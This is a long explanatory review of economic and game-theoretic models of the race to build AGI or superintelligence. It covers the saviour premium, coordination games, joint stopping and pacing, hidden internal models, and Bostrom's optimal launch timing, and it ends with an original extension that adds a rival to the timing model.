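The disaster term cancels only if the probability of disaster is the same whoever deploys. Suppose a developer thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. The advantage of leading over following, with S = 0, becomes

*0.8V − I + D(0.8 − 0.7).*

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". With D = 20 it is worth 2, more than the deployment cost of 1, so the developer prefers to deploy first at any positive V. Even if the system is worth almost nothing, the developer's expected loss is about 5 if it deploys and 6 if it lets the rival deploy. In this model, a larger D makes the developer more eager to deploy, so the people who most fear a catastrophe have the strongest motive to race. Tan reads public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning.

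Going first does reduce the risk if the rival is certain to deploy and its system is more dangerous. But each developer may believe that its own system is the safer one, in which case at least one of them is wrong. If the two systems are equally safe, both developers are acting on a premium that doesn't exist.

As with the factory, the damage a rival would cause is a reason to deploy first only if deploying first prevents it. Tan's game ends when somebody deploys, so he assumes that a safe system deployed first keeps the dangerous one out of use.

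### If the rival might wait too

Tan compares leading with following but leaves out a third outcome, in which neither state deploys. In the example where leading was worth −2.6 and following −4, each state would get 0 if neither deployed.

Tan compares the AGI race with nuclear deterrence and finds that the harm from a nuclear war does deter a first strike. His threshold for striking, (I + (1 − π)D)/π, is exactly the survival threshold from the AGI race when S = 0. The two cases differ because he assumes that a nuclear power that waits keeps the peace, with a payoff of about 0, while a state that waits in the AGI race gets the follower's payoff. Greater danger therefore fails to deter the AGI race because Tan assumes that the rival will deploy anyway.

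The general rule for expiring options fills the gap. Let s be the probability that the rival holds back if this state does, and let the outcome in which both hold back be worth 0. Then, with S = 0 and V in the suicide region, waiting is better when

*s > (πV − I) / ((1 − π)D).*

The numerator is the net gain from deploying first, and the denominator is the expected loss from a disaster. With V at 3, a state should wait if s is above 0.35 when D is 20, or above 0.07 when D is 100. The size of the disaster therefore matters a great deal, unless the rival is certain to deploy. When V is close to zero, the developer that thinks itself safer should also wait if the chance that its rival would wait is more than one in six.

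With nine independent rivals instead of one, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.35 only if each holds back with probability 0.89.

Tan defends the model by saying that it describes a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration as given. He also says it is consistent with how the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. But governments that didn't believe the warnings would also have accelerated, so the acceleration is weak evidence that a shared danger can't deter states that believe in it.

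*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) includes the outcome that Tan omits, but in its model AGI always arrives. Two countries choose only how fast to pursue it, either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to get AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss c. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with probability x, which is below one half.

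Accelerating therefore brings an expected advantage of (0.5 − x)(A − B). If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, this is 16. One country's payoffs are then:

| Own pace | Rival at baseline, c = 10 | Rival accelerates, c = 10 | Rival at baseline, c = 30 | Rival accelerates, c = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 60 | 34 | 60 | 14 |
| Accelerated | 66 | 50 | 46 | 30 |

When c is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, although both would get 60 if they stayed at baseline and only 50 if they both accelerated. When c is 30, a country does better to stay at baseline if its rival does, and to accelerate if its rival accelerates. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, because mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable and the countries have to settle on the better one.

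If the rival accelerates, the advantage of accelerating is 16 whether the shared cost, c, is 30 or 100. The shared cost cancels, as in Tan's model, because the country will bear it anyway. It doesn't cancel if the rival stays at baseline. A country should therefore stay at baseline if it thinks the chance that the rival will do so is above 16/c, which is about 53 percent when c is 30 and 16 percent when c is 100.

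The two models therefore imply the same choice against a rival that is certain to race. Once both states can wait, Tan's entire suicide region becomes a coordination game, because deploying there is worth less than 0 but more than following. A larger D widens both the region in which fear can drive states to deploy and the region in which they could both hold back without either being tempted to cheat.

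Other analyses reach similar conclusions. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe a race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a race model could create conditions for cooperation. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how large the risk must be for mutual restraint to be stable when both sides can refrain from building superintelligence altogether. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10 percent chance of losing control is enough. The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a commentator who had argued that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 percent. Ash's claim is closer to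 correct if doom is only about as bad as winning is good, and one reader objected that winning might be even better than doom is bad.

The 10 percent figure doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, since nobody loses while both sides refrain. But the worse losing is, the surer a side must be that the other will refrain before it should refrain too. Suppose the payoff is 1 for winning and −9 for doom, and the risk of doom is 20 percent. If the payoff for losing is −1, a side should refrain when it is more than 44 percent sure that the other will. If the payoff for losing is −5, it needs to be about 71 percent sure.

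Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same costs. If one believed that c was 10 and the other that it was 30, the first would accelerate whatever the second did, and the second's best reply would be to accelerate too, so one unworried country is enough to start the race. Each country also needs a way to check what the other is doing, so Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasize verification.

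In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and their investment earns some return in the meantime. Countries that would face a prisoner's dilemma in a single round can then sometimes cooperate, because each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. This works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and when mutual restraint gives the countries a better return in the meantime than mutual racing. The threat deters less as AGI gets closer, because there may be no later round in which to carry it out.

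### What else the thresholds leave out

The preemption threshold in Tan's model is low largely because the follower gets almost nothing when the leader's AGI is safe. In his example, raising the follower's share to 25 percent increases the threshold from 1.25 to 2.5, and a share of 40 percent increases it to 6.25. A country that could copy or buy the leader's technology within a year would therefore have much less reason to rush. However, Tan describes the follower as surrendering its sovereignty, while his equations give it a payoff of zero if the leader's AGI is safe. Treating domination by the leader as a negative payoff would strengthen the motive to race.

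The thresholds also don't give the best date to deploy. Tan lets V fluctuate at random, as in a standard option model, but compares payoffs at a single moment, so neither volatility nor growth appears in his results. He acknowledges this and leaves it to later work to price the option to wait. As a result, no one in the model weighs another year of research against the chance of being overtaken. In the example with V at 3 and D at 20, one more year at λ = 0.2 would raise the leader's payoff by about 0.8 if the rival stayed put. That is more than half of the 1.4 the leader gains by leading instead of following.

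### Changing the payoffs

Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. One is to add a penalty that appears only in the leader's payoff, so that it doesn't cancel out. A developer would deposit money before deploying and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the penalty must equal 2D, or 40 when D is 20, to raise the preemption threshold to the planner's 11.25. A penalty of 10 would raise it to 3.75.

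Tan's formula charges this penalty only when the system turns out to be unsafe, but he describes a deposit that an uncertified developer loses either way. Because that loss is certain, a deposit of 8 would be enough to stop an uncertified deployment below 11.25. For a disaster that threatened everyone, even this smaller sum could exceed what any company or state can pay, and Tan expects liability to be most useful against serious but survivable disasters. A deposit also requires an authority that can hold the money. A national regulator could do this for companies in its own country, but the race in Tan's model is between states.

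The other remedy is to share the prize. A "windfall clause" would commit the winner to passing on part of its gains, which would raise S. Raising the preemption threshold to the planner's would require giving the follower about 44 percent of the prize when D is 20 and 49 percent when D is 100. If the two sides split the prize equally, neither gains anything by deploying first. But the winner would have to hand over the money after it has won. If AGI gave the winner the decisive power that Tan assumes, the loser could not make it pay, and a state that foresaw this would still race.

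Tan also considers monitoring. A leader with reliable evidence that its rival is years from being able to deploy can ignore the rival and do more safety research. But a slower state that learns its rival is nearly ready could rush to deploy an unsafe system rather than lose. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing, so that a state loses less if its rival deploys first.

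## Models in which rivals can stop together

A state in Tan's model takes its rival's deployment as given, so the shared disaster Tan describes does not affect its decision. But developers can watch each other and respond, and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have said they would prefer to slow down if their competitors did too. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published two models of such firms in 2026. In both, a firm's option to wait expires only if its rival continues, and whether the rival continues depends on what it can see and what it expects.

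### Two firms that can stop for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance their technology at the same constant speed until each stops permanently. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The more advanced of the two technologies, the frontier, sets the hazard rate of a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good. The disaster can happen only during development, so once both firms have stopped, they keep earning profits without that risk.

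A firm compares the rate at which further development would raise its profits with the hazard rate, and stops when the hazard rate is higher. The gain from continuing depends on the rival's position. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the final frontier always lies between two bounds. The lower bound is where a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival stays at its initial level of technology. The upper bound is where a firm would stop if it was level with its rival and believed that the rival's technology would not advance. That belief is too optimistic while the rival is still advancing, because the firm keeps expecting a lead that it never gains.

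In one of their examples, the firms compete for shares of a prize. Counting time in years, a firm's own progress raises the value of its prize by 30 percent a year, and moving ahead of a level rival adds another 50 percent a year through a larger share. The hazard rate after t years is 0.2e^(0.4t). The upper bound therefore solves

*0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2e^(0.4t),*

which gives about 3.5 years. For the monopolist, the gain in share is 1/(e^t + 1), which shrinks as it gets further ahead, so it stops after about 1.9 years. If the firms could sign a binding agreement to stop together, neither would gain any share by continuing, and only the 30 percent would count.

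| Where the frontier stops | Years of development | Hazard rate at that point | Chance of disaster by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding agreement | 1.0 | 30% a year | 22% |
| Lower bound | 1.9 | 43% a year | 44% |
| Upper bound | 3.5 | 80% a year | 78% |

The firms can't achieve the outcome in the first row without the binding agreement. If both planned to stop after one year, either would do better by continuing alone until about year 2.3. Every plan to stop together before the upper bound fails for the same reason. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, firms with these numbers continue to the upper bound.

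The firms don't go past the upper bound of 3.5 years, because each sees immediately when the other stops. At that point, a firm whose rival has just stopped wants to stop as well, so either firm can stop knowing that the other will follow. Beyond it, both would rather stop together than continue. Greater danger also makes them stop sooner. If the hazard started at 40 percent a year instead of 20, the upper bound would fall to 1.7 years and the chance of disaster by then to 63 percent. That chance is still very high, so even when the firms observe each other perfectly, they stop much later than they would like.

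The result also depends on the risk disappearing when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard instead stays at the level the frontier has reached, a firm should compare its gain from continuing with λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the hazard, λ′ is how fast it is rising and r is the interest rate. In the example, this ratio never exceeds 0.4, while the gain from continuing against a rival that is level with the firm is 0.8, so the upper bound disappears. A higher hazard can even prolong such a race, because firms that already face a severe risk have less to lose.

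### When it takes time to notice a stop

If firms learn of a rival's stop only after a random delay, the one that stops first remains exposed to the disaster and falls behind while its rival keeps developing. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a simpler example. A firm's own progress raises its profits by 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 25 percent, the interest rate is 10 percent, and disaster would arrive after one year on average. Each firm gets 10 times its current annual profit if both stop, but only about 1.2 times if both race forever.

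Racing forever sustains itself once the average delay is longer than

*(λ − α + β) / (rα),*

where α is the gain from a firm's own progress and β the loss from its rival's. That is 15 years in the example. Such a long delay is tolerable because stopping together is worth so much more than racing. With a 15-year average delay, the chance that the rival notices before a disaster is only one in 16, but this is just enough to make stopping first as good as racing. With a disaster hazard of 60 percent a year instead of 100, the longest tolerable delay would be seven years.

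Beyond that limit, it is also still an equilibrium for both firms to stop at once, but a firm that expects its rival to race has no reason to stop. With a much shorter delay, every equilibrium ends in a stop. Each firm still wants to stop second, so both may continue for a while, and the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

### When the rival might never stop

Fudenberg and Koh next drop the assumption that each firm is certain its rival is rational, and allow for a rival that would never stop, whatever it saw. The outcome depends on how much a firm trusts that its rival would ever stop. With too little trust, both firms race forever in every equilibrium. With more, two rational firms can stop together on an agreed date, but they can also race forever. With more still, a firm benefits from stopping first and letting its rival follow, so two rational firms are unlikely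 to race forever.

Their formulas give these boundaries for the same example:

| Average delay in noticing a stop | Trust below which both always race | Trust above which stopping first pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 year | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 6 months | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| None | 4.7% | 4.7% |

In one example, two firms each see an 8.3 percent chance that the other would ever stop. If noticing a stop takes four years, they can both stop on an agreed date. If it takes one or two years, they race in every equilibrium. If it takes six months, each firm gains by stopping first. Faster detection therefore prevents early stopping when the delay falls below about 2.3 years, but restores it when the delay falls below about seven months.

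This happens because detection speed affects the two ways of stopping differently. If the firms agree on a date, each could keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped. When confirmation takes years, waiting for it is a bad idea because the disaster will probably come first. When confirmation is faster, waiting becomes attractive, but if both firms wait, neither stops and there is nothing to confirm. Once detection is fast enough, a firm no longer needs an agreed date, since it can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow before much harm is done.

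The trust thresholds are low because racing is almost worthless in this example, so a firm loses little by stopping in the hope that its rival will too. Reaching the threshold is enough for a firm to stop, but it doesn't make everyone safe, because the disaster eventually happens if either firm never stops. At 8.3 percent trust, the chance that both firms are willing to stop is below 1 percent, and at 50 percent trust it is 25 percent.

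### Pausing while safety catches up

A developer that halts training can usually start again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose any speed from 0 to 1 at every moment, so they can pause and resume. A safety threshold, which might stand for the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The firms face no risk while the frontier is at or below this threshold. When the frontier is above it, both face a hazard of disaster that can grow with the gap, and pausing doesn't remove the risk until the threshold catches up.

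The firms can therefore race at speed 1, or pace at speed g, which keeps them exactly on the threshold. To compare the two, Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard as the constant hazard rate at which racing forever from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the true hazard.

Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of α = 0.10, its rival's progress lowers them at β = 0.06, interest is r = 0.05 and g is 0.5. When both firms race, their profits grow by 4 percent a year. When both pace, profits grow by 2 percent a year. As multiples of current annual profit, each firm gets

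*joint pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / 0.03 = 33.3*

*joint racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + effective hazard) = 1 / (0.01 + effective hazard).*

If the effective hazard is 0.01 a year, racing is worth 50 and both firms prefer it to pacing. If the hazard is 0.03, racing is worth 25 and both firms prefer pacing, as they do whenever the effective hazard exceeds 0.02.

This isn't yet the equilibrium condition, because a firm chooses only its own speed and can't choose between joint pacing and joint racing. Fudenberg and Koh check whether either firm would want to deviate, and find three regions:

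- Only racing, if the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), here 0.02. Either firm would abandon joint pacing, because racing pays it more whatever its rival does.
- Both, if the effective hazard is between 0.02 and (1 − g)α, here 0.05. Pacing is an equilibrium if each firm expects the other to pace, and racing is an equilibrium if each expects the other to race.
- Only pacing, if the effective hazard is above 0.05. A firm that is slightly ahead gives up 5 percentage points of profit growth by slowing to the safe speed, and avoids a hazard larger than that until its rival catches up. It would do this even if the rival always raced.

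In the middle region, a firm can't bring about joint pacing just by slowing down. If its rival will race regardless, slowing down gives up a lead for temporary safety.

Even when pacing is an equilibrium, it doesn't arise from every starting point. With a constant hazard of 3 percent, firms that are level and already above the threshold would pause if safety needed less than about 6.4 years to catch up, and would otherwise keep racing. Pacing also requires a leader to let its rival draw level. At the same hazard, a leader on the threshold would do this only if its lead was less than about six years of full-speed development.

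Faster safety progress makes pacing possible at lower hazards, because firms give up less growth by staying safe. If g were 0.8, the two cutoffs would fall from 0.02 and 0.05 to 0.008 and 0.02. A hazard of 3 percent would then rule out the equilibrium in which both firms always race.

### Models that rivals can't see

AI companies often use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between a firm's internal progress and its deployment, and assume that rivals see a model only when it is deployed. A firm could then race in secret while its rival paced. By the time the rival noticed and began to race, the first firm would have a lead the rival could no longer close.

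Take the example above with a constant hazard of 3 percent, and suppose that each firm either races from the start or paces until it sees that the other has raced. The model then implies the following payoffs:

| Lag before a rival sees progress | Both pace | Race while the rival paces | Pace while the rival races | Both race | Chance of a pacing rival needed to justify pacing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
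| 1 year | 33.3 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 25.0 | 14% |
| 5 years | 33.3 | 28.7 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 52% |
| 10 years | 33.3 | 32.1 | 16.8 | 25.0 | 87% |

A longer lag makes secret racing more rewarding and pacing more dangerous. With a lag above about 11.8 years, a firm would cheat even if it were sure that its rival was pacing. These lags are long because profits in the example change slowly. If all the rates were ten times as high, the 11.8-year limit would fall to about 14 months.

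The last column gives the survival probability that a firm needs before it will wait, which depends on how soon the firm would find out it was wrong about its rival. With the same technology and the same hazard, the option to wait could be safe or already lost, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Past behaviour is therefore a poor guide, because two companies that have raced for years while hiding their models may be willing to pace if each can see what the other is training.

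Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators as one way to provide this information. These are outside experts, for instance from the evaluation organisation METR, who follow a company's internal research and report on its progress before deployment. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret advance takes less and less time. A lag that is harmless today may therefore become harmful later.

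But information about capabilities can also make a race worse. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they discover they are close. Fudenberg and Koh's firms benefit from seeing each other because they can respond by slowing down. If rivals can only decide how much safety to sacrifice, the same information may do harm.

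### Waiting to understand the technology

In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, safety improves on a fixed schedule. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), instead models two states that learn about a dangerous technology at an unpredictable pace. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the highest of three knowledge levels can deploy safely and win. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, while losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by e, a number less than 1 called enmity.

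Each state's behavior depends on what it expects to happen later. A leader may hold off on deploying, even though its rival could catch up, if it expects both to deploy only the safer version once they are level. If it expects recklessness instead, it has a reason to deploy early, partly to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. That motive disappears in a variant of the model where a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

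Partial improvements in safety can make these states stop waiting. In an example with enmity of 0.3, one state is one level ahead of the other. Deploying the most capable version carries a fixed risk of disaster. If that risk is above about 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait, and they deploy only the safer version if they draw level. If it is below about 17 percent, both always deploy the most capable version they can. With the draft's other numbers, cutting that risk from 21 to 16 percent raises the overall chance of disaster from about 4 to about 17 percent.

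Faster safety progress favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms can stay on a threshold below which there is no risk, so more safety research raises the speed at which they can develop safely. In the example from Stafford and colleagues, by contrast, the improvement in safety tempts both states to deploy the technology while it is still dangerous. Once both are deploying it anyway, further improvement reduces the overall risk. Lower enmity never raises the risk in this model, at least if the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available, which is the one that Stafford and colleagues study.

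They also find that an even race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A hostile state that is behind, but capable enough to win by cutting corners on safety, may deploy immediately. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a safer system. A state too far behind to have much chance would probably wait. Slowing a rival down could therefore make it either give up or act recklessly, depending on how far behind it ends up.

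### Unequal rivals, more rivals and unknown hazards

Fudenberg and Koh study two firms with identical payoffs. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states competing to build superintelligence, where one can be ahead and each chooses once whether to race or pause. In some cases both prefer a mutual pause but each fears that the other will race, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region. In other cases the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the state behind races because this is its best chance to overtake. Trust can't solve that problem, since the state behind would race even if it were certain that the leader would pause.

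Adding rivals raises the risk of catastrophe in Gan's (2026) *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models several AI labs that share that risk. Gan fits the model to a scenario in which three racing labs take 18 months to go from automating programming to surpassing human scientists, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served the labs' joint interests would lengthen this period to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6 percent. The risk would be 53 percent with two racing labs and 81 percent with four.

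Gan finds that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. In his model, however, each lab chooses one level of research effort for the whole period, so it cannot promise to slow down if the others do, or threaten to speed up if they don't. The model therefore leaves out the responses that sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and it may be too pessimistic about labs that can observe one another. With many labs, though, each has more rivals to watch. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, that above a critical market size firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

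In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, nobody controls how fast safety progresses, whereas real developers decide how much to spend on safety. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent reduces the risk only from 75 to about 54 percent, because the labs respond by racing faster.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know how the hazard depends on the technology. If the firms disagreed, one that thought the hazard was low could start the race alone, like the unworried country in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Better monitoring would let each firm see what the other was building, but it wouldn't settle their disagreement about how dangerous the technology was.

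## Calculated launch dates under safety progress, mortality and rivals

Rivals who manage to stop together still have to decide when to start again. Waiting gives them more time for safety research, but meanwhile people die of diseases that more capable AI might cure. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates the best time to launch a superintelligence, roughly an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He writes as if one decision-maker could pick the date, so his equations include no rivals, but it is fairly easy to add one.

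### Existing people and the 97 percent figure

Bostrom takes what philosophers call a person-affecting standpoint, counting only the interests of people who are alive now. An impersonal standpoint also counts people who might live in the future. From the person-affecting standpoint, each person who dies in human extinction loses the rest of their life, just as they would in an ordinary death. Bostrom therefore compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

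His simplest model allows two choices, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (just over 30), rounded. With a safe superintelligence, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

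*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,*

so whenever x is below 97 percent.

This result depends mostly on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the risk limit would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life after the launch were also twice as good. Bostrom told a critic that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97 percent, but that he didn't mean to call a risk that high acceptable. The comparison also assumes a choice between launching now and never launching, so it gives no value to the option of launching later.

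### How long to wait for safer systems

In the next model, the decision-maker can wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year. People die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year before a successful launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 after it. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, launching after t years gives an expected remaining life of

*(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.*

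The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. Bostrom solves for the best date. Rearranging his solution gives the level of risk at which to launch:

*(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).*

The starting risk isn't in this expression. It affects only how long the risk takes to fall to the right level.

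| Fall in risk per year | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none |
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
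| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

The waits come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, except for the 31.4-year wait, which corrects a mistake that a reader found in the published table when re-running the model.

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If research cuts the risk by a relative 1 percent a year, another year lowers a 50 percent risk to 49.5 percent, while about 2.5 percent of people die waiting. If research cuts the risk by 99 percent a year, waiting is well worth it, but the work is finished within about a year. The waits are longest at rates in between, where each year of research is worth the delay and many years are needed.

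Other assumptions move the date without changing this pattern. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. Discounting future years at 3 percent lengthens the wait to 11.3 years, because the distant centuries of extra life count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. If people also value each additional year of life less than the one before, the wait rises to 8.4 years, when the risk is still 21 percent.

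These are averages over people with different interests. With the same falling risk and no discounting, the formula gives a wait of about four months for someone with ten years left to live and nearly 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off would make the date earlier, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and can't wait as long.

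### A short pause once the system exists

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Until the system exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once it does, they can test it directly and use it in their work, so Bostrom expects a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns.

In one of his scenarios, developers take five years to build the system, and the risk falls by 5 percent a year while they do. Once they have it, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for 0.3 years, 25 percent for one year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent from then on. The first 1.3 years with the finished system therefore cut the risk by 48 percent, and the next five years cut the remaining risk by only 23 percent. The best pause after the system is built is 9.4 months if the risk started at 20 percent, 1.3 years if it started at 50 percent and 2.2 years if it started at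 80 percent. Across his scenarios, many of the best pauses are exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, because he assumes that progress slows at those points.

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker shorten the building period too. At a starting risk of 50 percent, the best choice is to skip all five years and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have existed. At 80 percent, the best choice is not to speed up at all. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The first half of that advice depends on the burst of safety progress being just as large for developers who arrive with five years' less preparation. He argues that the burst will occur but has no data on its size, and if it depends on preparation, hurrying could make it smaller.

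In the models so far, the decision-maker knows the risk and waits for it to fall. In a further model, the decision-maker doesn't know the risk when the system first exists, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Each time research cuts the risk by another fifth, the developers test the system and update their beliefs according to whether it passes. The best policy is then to launch after good results and wait after bad ones, so no single launch date is best. In the scenario above, the average wait is 1.1 years if the true risk started at 1 percent, 3.1 years if it started at 50 percent and 5.5 years if it started at 99 percent.

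Tests can lengthen or shorten the wait. In this scenario they lengthen the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduce the risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another, where the system already exists and progress is faster in the middle years, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Tests leave people better off in both cases, but by only 1.3 percent in the first and 3.0 percent in the second. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. He adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers let the results change what they do.

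### How a pause can go wrong

In the calculations, every pause works as intended, but Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could do harm. Some involve losing the option to pause later. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. People will also take later warnings less seriously if campaigners call for a pause, nobody listens and no catastrophe follows.

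A pause may also push AI development underground or into less cooperative countries, and an exemption for national security would shift it to the military, where there would be less openness and a greater danger of coups. Parties to a treaty may cheat in secret or accuse one another of cheating. Even campaigning for a pause could intensify the race by drawing attention to AI's strategic importance.

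Another danger is that chips and algorithms keep improving while AI development is paused. Developers could then make a sudden leap when the pause ends, and the world would have had no practice with the systems in between. During the pause, people would remain exposed to the dangers of existing AI. The pause might also never end, or might require controls that push the world towards totalitarianism. Bostrom also mentions badly designed rules, recession, violent extremism and a backlash in which AI companies sideline safety researchers.

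He gives no probabilities for these, and he acknowledges that a failed campaign could still do good by increasing funding for safety. One reader objected that several items on the list describe a pause that fails, and so don't show that a successful one would be harmful. That is true, but anyone deciding whether to campaign for a pause has to consider both outcomes.

The form of the pause affects which dangers matter most. A leading developer can spend its lead on safety work without any new law or treaty, and this kind of pause is unlikely to last forever because it ends when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom puts current leads at a few months, which might cover the 3.6-month pause but not the 1.3-year one. A government moratorium could last longer, and a well-enforced international ban longer still, but both are more likely to outlast their purpose. If two states are level in AI development,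 he suggests suspending large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

### Adding a rival

The following extension is an original calculation, not Bostrom's. It counts only a person's chance of living to see a good launch, whoever carries it out, and assumes that the first launch determines the outcome. A developer's launch risk p falls at rate k, and people die at rate m. A rival launches at hazard rate h, and its launch goes wrong with probability p_r.

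Suppose the developer waits for a short time dt. Its own risk falls by kp·dt, which is the gain. With probability m·dt a given person dies and loses a chance of 1 − p of a good launch. With probability h·dt the rival launches first, which replaces a chance of 1 − p with a chance of 1 − p_r, a loss of p_r − p. The developer should keep waiting as long as the gain exceeds the two losses, so the best moment to launch is when

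*k·p = m(1 − p) + h(p_r − p).*

The same condition comes from writing out the whole chance of a good outcome for a planned launch at time T,

*∫₀ᵀ h·e^(−(m+h)t)·(1 − p_r) dt + e^(−(m+h)T)·(1 − p(T)),*

and setting its derivative to zero. If p_r is constant, the developer should launch when its own risk has fallen to (m + h·p_r) / (k + m + h).

Let p start at 0.5, with k = 0.25 and m = 0.025. If there is a rival, h = 0.2, which gives the rival an 18 percent chance of launching within a year.

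| Rival | Best wait | Own risk at launch | Chance of a good outcome | Chance if the developer plans to wait 6.8 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.8 years | 9% | 77% | 77% |
| Risk stays at 50% | 2.6 years | 26% | 61% | 54% |
| Certain ruin | 11 weeks | 47% | 50% | 20% |
| Always exactly as safe as the developer | 6.8 years | 9% | 69% | 69% |

A rival that never gets safer shortens the best wait by more than four years. If the rival's launch is certain to end in ruin, there is almost no reason to wait, because waiting the 11 weeks raises the chance of a good outcome by only about 0.1 percentage points.

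If the rival is always exactly as safe as the developer, p_r − p is zero and h drops out. A launch by the rival on any given day is then as good as one by the developer, and the developer could get ahead only by launching earlier, when the risk is higher. The rival still lowers the chance of a good outcome from 77 to 69 percent because it may launch too soon, and the developer can't prevent that by hurrying.

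So fear of being overtaken is a reason to launch early only for a developer that is safer than its rival. Tan calls this motive the saviour premium. The second row assumes that the rival makes no safety progress for years while the developer's risk keeps falling. The formula assumes, as Tan does, that a good first launch stops the rival permanently.

A short pause right after the system is built is much easier to justify than a long one. In Bostrom's initial burst, k is about 1.2. With h = 0.2, the developer should keep pausing while its own risk is above 9 percent if the rival's risk is 50 percent, and above 16 percent if the rival's risk is 100 percent. Even if the rival is expected within a year on average (h = 1), those cutoffs rise only to 24 and 46 percent. In the slower year that follows, k is only 0.29, and the cutoffs reach 24 and 44 percent even at h = 0.2.

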